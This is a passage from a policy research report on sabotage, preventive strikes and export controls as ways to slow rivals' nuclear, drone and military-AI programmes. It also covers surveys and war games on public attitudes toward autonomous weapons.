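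By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). But Iran has not let them into any of the facilities bombed in June 2025. In October 2026 Grossi said verification was continuing only at the Bushehr nuclear power station. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to make them for 17 months.

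*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and insisted that nobody misuse what inspectors learn. Iran may be exaggerating these fears to hide its uranium, but this is also an example of the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran has already been attacked, and it says inspections might help bring about another attack.

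Iran also retaliated, launching missiles at Israel in June 2025 and striking Dimona, an Israeli town near a nuclear facility, during the 2026 war. Iranian state television called the Dimona strike revenge for an attack on Natanz, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

There is also some evidence of concession. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war in June 2026, and that Grossi said Iran's pledge not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification. Iran conceded little by making this pledge, because it had always denied wanting a bomb. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American strikes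 had resumed by July and that US intelligence analysts thought they were unlikely to soften Iran's position.

So far, the evidence does not show that Iran raced to rebuild after the strikes. Grossi said in October 2026 that there were no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Sky News Arabia's *غروسي* (2026). The Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai thinks the strikes caused a significant delay, though he told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that Iran still has the resources to rebuild.

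This is the best evidence for the attackers' case, but it mainly concerns sites they already knew about. A government that had learned from the strikes would leave the ruins alone and work elsewhere. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that a new report in September 2026 raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, another nuclear site, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Without inspectors, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a country has stopped its programme or learned to hide it.

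### Whether sabotage and preventive attack are legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council under Chapter VII and self-defence under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. Very few would extend this to a weapon that a rival might finish and use years later, so most preventive attacks are illegal.

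Israel said that its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council imposed no penalty. In 2025 the United States told the Council that its strikes on Iran were collective self-defence alongside Israel. Israel could argue that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, since the two had exchanged missile attacks in 2024. That argument would not help a state that attacked a rival's weapons programme without earlier fighting.

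The attacks that delayed weapons programmes the most came before the threat was imminent, when the attacker had the weakest legal claim to self-defence.

Roscini concludes that the same general legal rules apply to sabotage by computer, even when it aims to stop nuclear weapons. An operation like Stuxnet at least violates the target's sovereignty, and if the attacker wants to coerce the target, it is also an unlawful intervention in the target's affairs. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law of cyber warfare, treats Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement among its experts about whether it amounted to an armed attack. If it did, Iran would have been entitled to respond with force in self-defence.

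A saboteur might instead claim to be taking a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking its obligations. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force, so temporary disruption would be easier to justify than broken machinery. Iran had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, so its opponents could at least point to a possible breach.

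No treaty forbids states to make autonomous weapons, so a government that sabotaged a rival's programme today would be interfering with legal work. If the Geneva talks ever produce a binding ban, a party that caught another violating it would have a better legal case for limited, non-forcible interference, but still no general right to bomb the violator's factories. A public threat to bomb a data centre is also legally doubtful, because the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as the use of force.

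Refusing to sell parts raises fewer legal problems than any other form of spoiling, because states are usually free to decide what they export unless they have agreed otherwise in a treaty.

### Why autonomous weapons are a harder target

Nuclear programmes probably offer an attacker close to the best conditions it could hope for. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, and a country usually makes them at a few large plants. In the Second World War, Germany's reactor research depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway. Even so, attacks have usually delayed programmes by months or a few years, and Iran's surviving uranium limited what further bombing could achieve.

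Autonomous weapons depend on software, which is easier to preserve than uranium. Destroying nine of ten equal uranium stores eliminates 90 per cent of the stock, but a country that keeps a copy of its targeting software at each of ten sites can restore it from a single surviving copy. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy would have only a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Hidden damage to software is also easier to repair. Iran had to replace broken centrifuges, but a programmer who finds a corrupted file can restore a clean version in an afternoon.

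The hardware also has few choke points, since most of it is cheap and widely sold. The main exception is the few plants that make the most advanced chips, but attacking one would hurt civilian industry around the world.

Delay also has a different effect on a weapon that armies need in large numbers. A single nuclear bomb can change a country's security, so the date of the first one matters most, but one autonomous drone changes very little. If a factory makes 1,000 drones a month and an attack closes it for three months, the army ends up with 3,000 fewer. That could matter a great deal in a war but would hardly affect when the technology arrives. Strikes on drone factories therefore make more sense as part of an existing war than as a way to stop a rival from acquiring autonomous weapons.

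Hymans's argument about management could apply to autonomous weapons, but mainly once an army tries to use them. A small team can write useful targeting software without the huge, disciplined organisation that a nuclear bomb requires, so bad management is less likely to stop the research. It could easily stop an army from using the software well, and Horowitz and Scharre expect that stage to matter most. An attack might then help a badly managed rival by giving its generals a reason to stop quarrelling over budgets and doctrine, much as the Osirak raid led to Jafar's release from house arrest.

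The United States, China and Russia, the main competitors in military AI, have nuclear weapons, unlike all the targets of the attacks described here, from Germany to Iran. An open attack on one of their weapons programmes would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that Israel did not face in 1981 or 2007. Covert sabotage would be safer, but Stuxnet suggests that it would achieve less. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is more relevant to a strong state that wants to hold back a weaker neighbour, although a neighbour that needs only commercial parts and copied software could recover faster than Iraq or Iran did.

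Of the effects of past attacks, the damage to inspection is the most likely to recur with autonomous weapons. Iran had decades of agreements with the IAEA and still shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. No inspection system for autonomous weapons exists yet, and a government that had already suffered sabotage would have good reason to refuse one. An attacker that tried spoiling early could therefore lose a later chance at regulating.

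## Interference with drone and AI programmes since 2022

Nuclear programmes are the best-documented targets of sabotage and attack, but drone and AI programmes have much more in common with autonomous weapons. Since 2022 governments have interfered with these programmes mainly by withholding chips and other parts and, during wars, by bombing factories. Most of the drones involved still attack targets that a person has chosen, but the same factories could make autonomous versions with many of the same parts.

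### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop leading AI models for civilian and military purposes. The policy has changed direction several times since.

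| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | Halted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip made for that market |
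| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Began considering sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to advanced chips and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes the H20 reversal as quiet. By contrast, President Trump publicly announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China and that the US government would take a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold none there by late February. Beijing had already started steering companies towards domestic chips, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip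 edge in China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Supply denial works slowly, so a government has to keep it up for years. The American controls have rarely gone a year without a major change, and each loosening lets Chinese buyers stock up before the next restriction.

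The November 2026 rule is meant to close a gap that doesn't involve smuggling: a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing any. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

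### Smuggling and military buyers

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had never acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

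Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

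Some American chips reach China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies, units and institutions, including shell firms and businesses that rent out computing power. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting the chips. The Wire China reports that PLA buyers asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025.

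In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report finding hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware. These requests do not prove that the hardware was delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses it. Many of the documents they reviewed required domestic technology instead.

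Records of completed purchases are stronger evidence. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026. The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on an American blacklist since 2001. But it bought the two chips for its management school, so they may not be for weapons work. Its cybersecurity school also rented servers containing eight H200s each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* describes a similar purchase by the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and robotics.

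These orders are tiny compared with the flow of smuggled chips. If each of the PLA's 540 requests had been for 16 chips, the number that one PLA laboratory asked for in May 2025, the total would be 8,640, or about 1.3 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. To keep that many chips from the PLA, the United States would have to stop nearly all smuggling and prevent civilian companies in China from reselling or renting out their own chips. The new limit on remote access probably won't help much, because a foreign data centre could rent dozens of eight-chip servers to Chinese customers without reaching the limit.

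### How much the controls slow Chinese AI

The controls have had more effect on Chinese AI as a whole. Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026 it had 34 per cent and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The shift looks like a successful Chinese response, and Huang has used it to argue against the controls.

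But Huawei is gaining share in a market that is short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory chips. With Chinese-made memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 per cent until 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall from about 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is growing faster.

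CFR attributes this to the controls on chipmaking machines, which have kept China's leading manufacturer on an older process. These controls seem harder to get around than those on finished chips. A smuggler can hide a server in a shipment of ordinary ones, but the most advanced chipmaking machines are enormous, come from very few companies and need regular servicing by their makers.

It is hard to say how much time China has lost. If its computing power would otherwise double every year, losing a third of it would put China about seven months behind, and losing half would put it a year behind. On the same assumption, Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggling has saved China about seven months. The delay in AI may be shorter than the delay in computing power, since better algorithms can partly make up for missing chips.

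### Whether chips are what limits autonomous weapons

*From Shahed to Geran*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that since early 2025 many Gerans, Russia's version of an Iranian one-way attack drone, have sent data back to their operators through two Chinese modems and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. Software that recognises vehicles needs a somewhat better processor, but still a cheap and widely sold one rather than a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100.

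Advanced chips matter mostly for training the software, and the same proportional shortage delays a large training run longer than a small one. Suppose that a program for recognising vehicles takes 5,000 chip-hours to train. An army with 16 chips could finish in 13 days, and controls that left it with 8 would delay it by another 13 days. If software for coordinating a large swarm takes 50 million chip-hours, an army with 10,000 chips would need about seven months, and controls that left it with 5,000 would delay it by another seven months.

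The PLA may also get its most advanced software from companies. McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a system that would use a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on American-designed chips, to control groups of uncrewed vehicles. They argue that restrictions on civilian AI companies will therefore slow the PLA too. This is reasonable, but DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and once a suitable model exists, chip controls can only make it harder to run, adapt or improve.

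### China's controls on drone parts

China is in a better position to deny its rivals simple drones, because it makes most of the world's small ones and many of their parts. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for some drone engines, imaging equipment and radios. A year later it banned exports of any civilian drone that the seller knew was meant for military use.

Russia has continued to get Chinese parts anyway. CSIS found Chinese engines, antennas, modems and radios in Gerans, and Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* describes the Garpiya, a related Russian drone built with Chinese components. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic drones to Ukraine but not to Russia. China replied that it strictly controls such exports.

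Ukrainian manufacturers adapted by buying Chinese parts through other countries and making more of their own. In March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 small attack drones that it said contained no Chinese components. The batch was a demonstration, equal to less than 0.1% of the roughly 2.2 million drones that Ukraine's government said the country produced in 2024. The controls made Ukrainian drones more expensive and supplies less reliable, but production still rose quickly.

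The American company Skydio had a harder time. China sanctioned it in October 2024 after it sold drones to Taiwan's fire service, and Skydio lost its battery supplier. It rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring, about six months later. Skydio's drones were mainly for reconnaissance, but a manufacturer of autonomous weapons could depend just as heavily on a single battery supplier.

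Denying a part also encourages the buyer to find another source, which makes the next denial less effective. In December 2025 the United States stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for sale, partly to create a market for domestic manufacturers. Taiwan is also building a drone industry that avoids Chinese parts. These substitutes will probably cost more for years, but an army that expects a war with China may be willing to pay the difference.

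### Ukrainian strikes on Russian drone factories

Ukraine has conducted the largest campaign against another country's drone industry. Its best-known target is a Russian factory that makes Geran drones in the Alabuga industrial zone at Yelabuga, more than 1,000 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian drones first hit the area in April 2024, and Ukraine reported more strikes in 2025.

Production has increased greatly since then. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* used satellite images to track the site's growth from two buildings under construction in 2021 to as many as 116 by early 2026, with housing for about 20,000 workers. Most other estimates come from Ukrainian military intelligence, including those in United24 Media, Ukrinform's *Russia can produce up to 2,700 strike drones per month* and Euromaidan Press's *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter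 Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*.

| When | Reported production | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2023 | About 300 drones in total | Yelabuga |
| September 2025 | Up to 2,700 strike drones a month | Russia |
| Early 2026 | More than 5,500 drones a month | Yelabuga |
| Plan for 2026 | About 5,000 strike drones and 4,200 decoys a month, on average | Russia |
| August 2026 | About 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month | Russia |

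The figures are rough and cover different things, but they all show far more production than Russia's original plan of about 6,000 drones in total by August 2025. The number for August 2026 is smaller, but it covers only the newest models, and CSIS reports that Russia had cut production of older ones while it changed its production lines, so it is not evidence that the strikes worked. Aris (2026), in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*, attributes the change to cheap interceptors, which had become too good at shooting down the slower drones.

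It is unclear how much damage Ukraine did. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* called Yelabuga "untouched" in early 2026, but Ukrinform's *Drones strike Shahed UAV production plant in Tatarstan* had quoted a Ukrainian official saying drones had struck the town. Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds air defense towers around drone factory* reported that a partisan group with agents at the plant saw new defensive towers there and took them as proof of earlier damage. Several strikes may have hit the industrial zone without stopping the main production lines.

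Rising production doesn't prove that the strikes were useless either. Suppose a factory makes 3,000 drones a month and adds 150 to its monthly output each month. A strike that halves production for the first month reduces Russia's output by 1,500 drones, about 3 per cent of the year's total. A chart of annual production would barely show this, but Ukrainian cities would face 1,500 fewer attempted attacks.

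Russia has also had to protect the site. It put metal nets over the roofs in the summer of 2023, before the first strike. By October 2026 there were 33 air-defence positions around the zone, according to DSnews.ua's *Росія посилила захист дронових заводів в "Алабузі"* (2026). Even if the factory keeps working, the threat of a strike stops Russia from using those air defences to protect its refineries or air bases.

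Ukraine also hit the Kupol factory in Izhevsk, which makes the Garpiya drone, on 1 July 2025. By the end of that year, drones from Izhevsk carried a new 16-element antenna that resists jamming, so the factory was still making and improving them. Ukraine also repeatedly struck a smaller plant at Taganrog that supplies components, most recently in January 2026, according to bne IntelliNews.

Air defences may have achieved more. According to CSIS, Ukraine intercepted 77 per cent of Gerans in February 2024 and 97 per cent that May. The share that got through fell from 23 to 3 per cent, which protected Ukraine about as well as destroying seven-eighths of the drones at the factory would have. That success didn't last because Russia redesigned the antennas, added more explosives and eventually switched to jet engines.

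### Iran's drone industry and data centres in the Gulf

Israel and the United States attacked drone factories and storage sites in Iran during the wars of 2025 and 2026. Most public claims about the damage come from the attackers, and there are no reliable production figures from before and after the strikes. The strikes probably reduced the number of drones Iran could launch during the fighting, but they came too late to stop the drones' design from spreading.

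In 2022 Russia bought a licence to make the Iranian drone, and it later replaced most of the Iranian parts. China showed a copy at an air show in 2024. The United States used its own copy, called LUCAS, against Iran in the 2026 war. By then, destroying every drone factory in Iran would not have deprived Russia of the airframe design. A design for an autonomous weapon could spread in the same way, and its software could spread much faster.

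In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions.

These attacks support the MAIM proposal's assumption that data centres are hard to defend. Relatively cheap drones got through in countries with expensive air defences. But the sites mostly ran ordinary services for businesses, and there is no evidence that the damage delayed a major AI project, let alone a military one. Customers who kept copies elsewhere could resume work within hours or days. A company training a large model might lose much more, unless it had another site with enough free chips.

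The strikes also harmed people who had nothing to do with the war, since one building can host a bank, a delivery company and a government ministry.

### Why wartime strikes say little about peacetime sabotage

All of these strikes took place during wars, so they are weak evidence about an operation against a rival in peacetime. The biggest difference is that a peacetime attack, such as bombing a Chinese drone factory, could start a war. Ukraine did not face that risk when it bombed Yelabuga, because Russia was already attacking it daily.

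Ukraine's attacks were meant to reduce the number of drones arriving the following month, whereas a state trying to slow an arms race wants to delay its rival's acquisition of a new capability by years.

Targets also behave differently in wartime, so sabotage may be more effective in peacetime than the Russian case suggests. Russia was spending on drones at wartime rates, had urgent orders to fill and could test every change in combat. A peacetime government might take months to replace a broken machine because of budgets and paperwork. However, a peacetime saboteur may get only one chance before the target improves its security, while a wartime attacker can hit the same factory repeatedly.

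Peacetime supply controls are closer to what a spoiler would do to a rival with nuclear weapons. They are less likely to cause a war, and the United States has used them against China for four years. But they are public, so the target knows what to replace.

### How the targets responded

The targets' main responses were substitution, dispersal, counter-controls and faster investment. It is often unclear whether interference caused these responses, because governments had other reasons for them.

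| Response | Example | Did interference cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Izhevsk replaced the drone's Iranian engine, satellite receiver and flight controller with Chinese and Russian parts | Partly; Russia wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers |
| Dispersal | Russia made similar drones at both Yelabuga and Izhevsk | Probably not; Izhevsk started in 2023, before Ukraine's strikes |
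| Counter-controls | China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024 | Very likely; the ban came a day after new American chip controls |
| Faster investment | Huawei expanded its production of AI chips | Partly; China already wanted its own chip industry |

Substitution was fastest where many companies make similar parts. Izhevsk, for example, could choose between two Chinese copies of the same German engine. Substitution has been much slower for AI chips, where Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until 2030. A state that wants to cause a long delay would therefore do better to target parts that few companies can make, but simple autonomous weapons contain few such parts.

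Russia has dispersed production less than one might expect. It kept expanding Yelabuga even though Ukraine could reach it, presumably because a single large site with its own housing, college and railway is more efficient. CSIS thinks Russia may yet open a site elsewhere.

Counter-controls can hurt the state that started the dispute. Many military drones use thermal cameras with germanium lenses to see at night, so China's ban on germanium exports, a response to chip controls, could have slowed American drone programmes. China suspended the ban in November 2025 under a trade truce. By then, chips had become part of the bargaining. McFaul and Bresnick note reports that the two presidents might discuss the chip restrictions at their 2026 summit. Such talks would make the restrictions easier to trade away and less reliable as a way to delay the PLA.

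A spoiler's greatest worry is that its target will respond by investing faster, and China's chip industry is the most likely example. If US export controls eventually lead China to build an independent industry that it would otherwise have gone without, the United States will have given up its main source of influence over Chinese AI for a delay of a few years. But current production figures suggest that China is still some way from having such an industry.

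### Proposals to stop autonomous weapons from spreading

The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* proposes applying counterproliferation directly to some autonomous weapons. It recommends that the United States judge each weapon by its military value, its effect on regional rivalries and how easily others could acquire it. The United States might share some systems, such as defences against drone attacks, and accept binding limits on its own use of others.

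The article uses an imaginary autonomous fighter jet of 2050 to show where a government might intervene. A rival could capture the jet, buy its software from smugglers or build its own jet. Captured software might be useless in another aircraft because its makers would have tuned it to one jet's engines and weapons. A rival building its own jet would need test ranges, factories, trained crews and perhaps chips that can withstand radiation from a nuclear explosion. Few civilian products need such chips, so spies could look for them, and a government could intercept or sabotage them.

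This list is sensible for a fighter jet but would be much less useful against small drones. The article concedes that simple autonomous weapons are almost trivial to build, and hobbyists can find instructions online for a self-aiming paintball gun. It is much harder to make a weapon that still works in fog or when its target is half hidden.

The article also raises the possibility that if a state is going to field an unreliable autonomous weapon whatever anyone does, its rivals might be safer if the weapon worked better. The United States could then have a reason to help with testing, or even to provide better software. Sabotage that makes a weapon less reliable without stopping its deployment would increase the danger, including to civilians or neighbouring armies.

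### What is known about covert sabotage

Almost nothing is publicly known about covert sabotage of military AI. No government has admitted to it, and there is no well-documented case of it delaying an autonomous weapon. The nearest cases come from the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in July 2025 that hackers had wiped the data of Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer, and disrupted its production. But this was a wartime attack that the attackers announced themselves, and nobody outside the company can measure how long the recovery took.

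The lack of known cases doesn't show that sabotage is rare. If a targeting program keeps failing, its developers may blame bad data, and they may be right. Accidents and ordinary mistakes are so common in software that careful sabotage could easily be mistaken for one.

Public cases may also misrepresent how often sabotage works. Suppose states carry out 100 operations and half succeed. If outsiders learn of 10 per cent of the successes and 50 per cent of the failures, they will hear about 5 successes and 25 failures and conclude that sabotage works only a sixth of the time. If attackers boast about their successes instead, outsiders will overestimate the success rate. Even the attacker may not know how much an operation delayed the programme, since the people who can best judge this work for the target.

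## Surveys, experiments and war games

Governments keep most sabotage secret, and no binding limit on autonomous weapons exists yet, so some researchers use polls, experiments and war games to study how people make choices about arms control and sabotage. Unlike historians, they can change one condition at a time or run the same crisis again. But few of their subjects are government leaders, and none face the consequences of what they choose.

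### What the public says

Public opinion has some legal weight. The Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, protects people under the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies, and campaigners argue that public revulsion therefore counts against autonomous weapons. The research company Ipsos has run three international polls on these weapons, the later two for the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) covers the first two, and its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) covers the third.

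| When | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 (20,505 adults) | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The rise after 2017 may partly reflect the change in which countries were polled. The averages also hide large differences between countries. In 2018 opposition reached 78 per cent in Turkey, while half of Indians supported the weapons. In the latest poll India was the only country where a majority approved, according to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*.

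In the survey reported in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), opponents of autonomous weapons could give more than one reason. Two-thirds said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42 per cent that they might malfunction. The survey's wording may have encouraged moral answers, because respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons.

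A 2019 YouGov poll in ten European countries came closer to measuring support for regulation. Almost three in four respondents wanted their government to work for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019), and 13 per cent did not, according to Swissinfo's *Poll*. But people who want a ban in general might not want one that their country's main rival refuses to join.

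The newest large survey found more permissive attitudes. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

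This doesn't show that the public has changed its mind since 2021. The system in the question was defensive, which probably made it more acceptable. An average can also be above the midpoint when most people are below it. For example, if 55 per cent of respondents chose 3 and 45 per cent chose 6, the average would be 4.35. The survey also left out Russia, India, Israel and Ukraine.

In the survey, belief in the benefits of AI was the best predictor of support for its military use, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Moral opposition to machines that kill had almost no association with support for military AI overall. It was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but belief in AI's benefits had an association about four times as strong.

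People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. The security dilemma may explain this, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous and expects rival armies to have it may want their own army to have it too. The data are also consistent with other explanations, such as that people who see large risks think AI is important.

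### What changes people's minds

Survey experiments can help show how people would react if a rival deployed autonomous weapons first, which an ordinary poll cannot do. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so a difference in the answers probably comes from the difference in wording. Horowitz (2016) used this method in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* and found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, or that the weapons would protect American troops.

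*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, gives figures for what is apparently the same 2015 American experiment. Support was 61 per cent when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were offensive and worked no better. The descriptions differ in both purpose and effectiveness, so the 20-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of protecting soldiers.

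The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), published by the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's questions led people to weigh costs and benefits and so could not measure their underlying moral views. This is a good objection if the question is whether the weapons offend the public conscience. But Horowitz's experiment is more informative about the position of a government that wants to keep a treaty after its rival deploys the weapons, because its voters will have heard about the costs.

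Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes toward autonomous weapons depends on how strong their moral convictions are and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to what it might do. Better software could reassure someone who fears mistakes, but not someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

Later experiments suggest that fear of mistakes matters. *Algorithmic Aversion* examined three concerns among Americans: accidents, unclear responsibility, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended especially on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk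 of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries.

Rosendorf and colleagues also varied the enemy, because many American experiments had used terrorists as targets, which might have exaggerated support. Support did not differ significantly between scenarios with a terrorist group and those with an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others, though people in China may be more careful about criticising military technology in a survey.

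People's preference for a human operator may also be weaker than the debate over human control implies. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71 per cent of respondents wanted their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones. A 2024 survey in Japan found no significant preference between the two, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. The Japanese respondents cared more about protecting civilians than protecting soldiers.

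These results are discouraging for a ban that relies on public pressure. If people oppose autonomous weapons partly because they fear errors, their opposition will probably weaken as the weapons become more accurate, even if the weapons make accidental war more likely. It may also weaken when a rival fields them, which is when a treaty would most need support. Several of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty under that kind of pressure from a rival.

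### Opinion on strikes and retaliation

Experiments on preventive attack mostly concern nuclear weapons. In a study published in 2013, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American adults about a country that was close to building its first nuclear bomb. Support for a strike on its nuclear sites was more than ten percentage points lower if the country was a democracy. Respondents found democracies less threatening and thought attacking them was more immoral. This suggests that the public can care about both the weapon and who owns it.

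Public support also depends on the kind of attack. In January 2023, researchers showed 1,046 American adults hypothetical military strikes that differed in the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths had the strongest effect on support. But when the deaths and the chance of success were the same, people still clearly preferred some weapons to others. They preferred cyberattacks most, ahead of conventional strikes.

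Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack, even when the damage was comparable. A state considering covert sabotage might therefore expect it to provoke less public anger than an air strike would. This gives some support to the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, but a president with classified evidence and angry generals may react differently from survey respondents.

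Nobody appears to have tested directly how people choose between regulating and spoiling. An experiment could describe a rival's autonomous weapons programme, vary how well inspectors could detect cheating and how likely the rival was to retaliate, and ask participants to choose between a treaty, sabotage and a faster programme of their own. It would be even more valuable with officials, who know more than the public about what their government can do.

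### A war game with autonomous forces

In a war game, players make a series of decisions and have to respond to each other. RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong ran one in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems, to see how these systems affected deterrence and escalation in a crisis that had not gone nuclear. RAND published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*.

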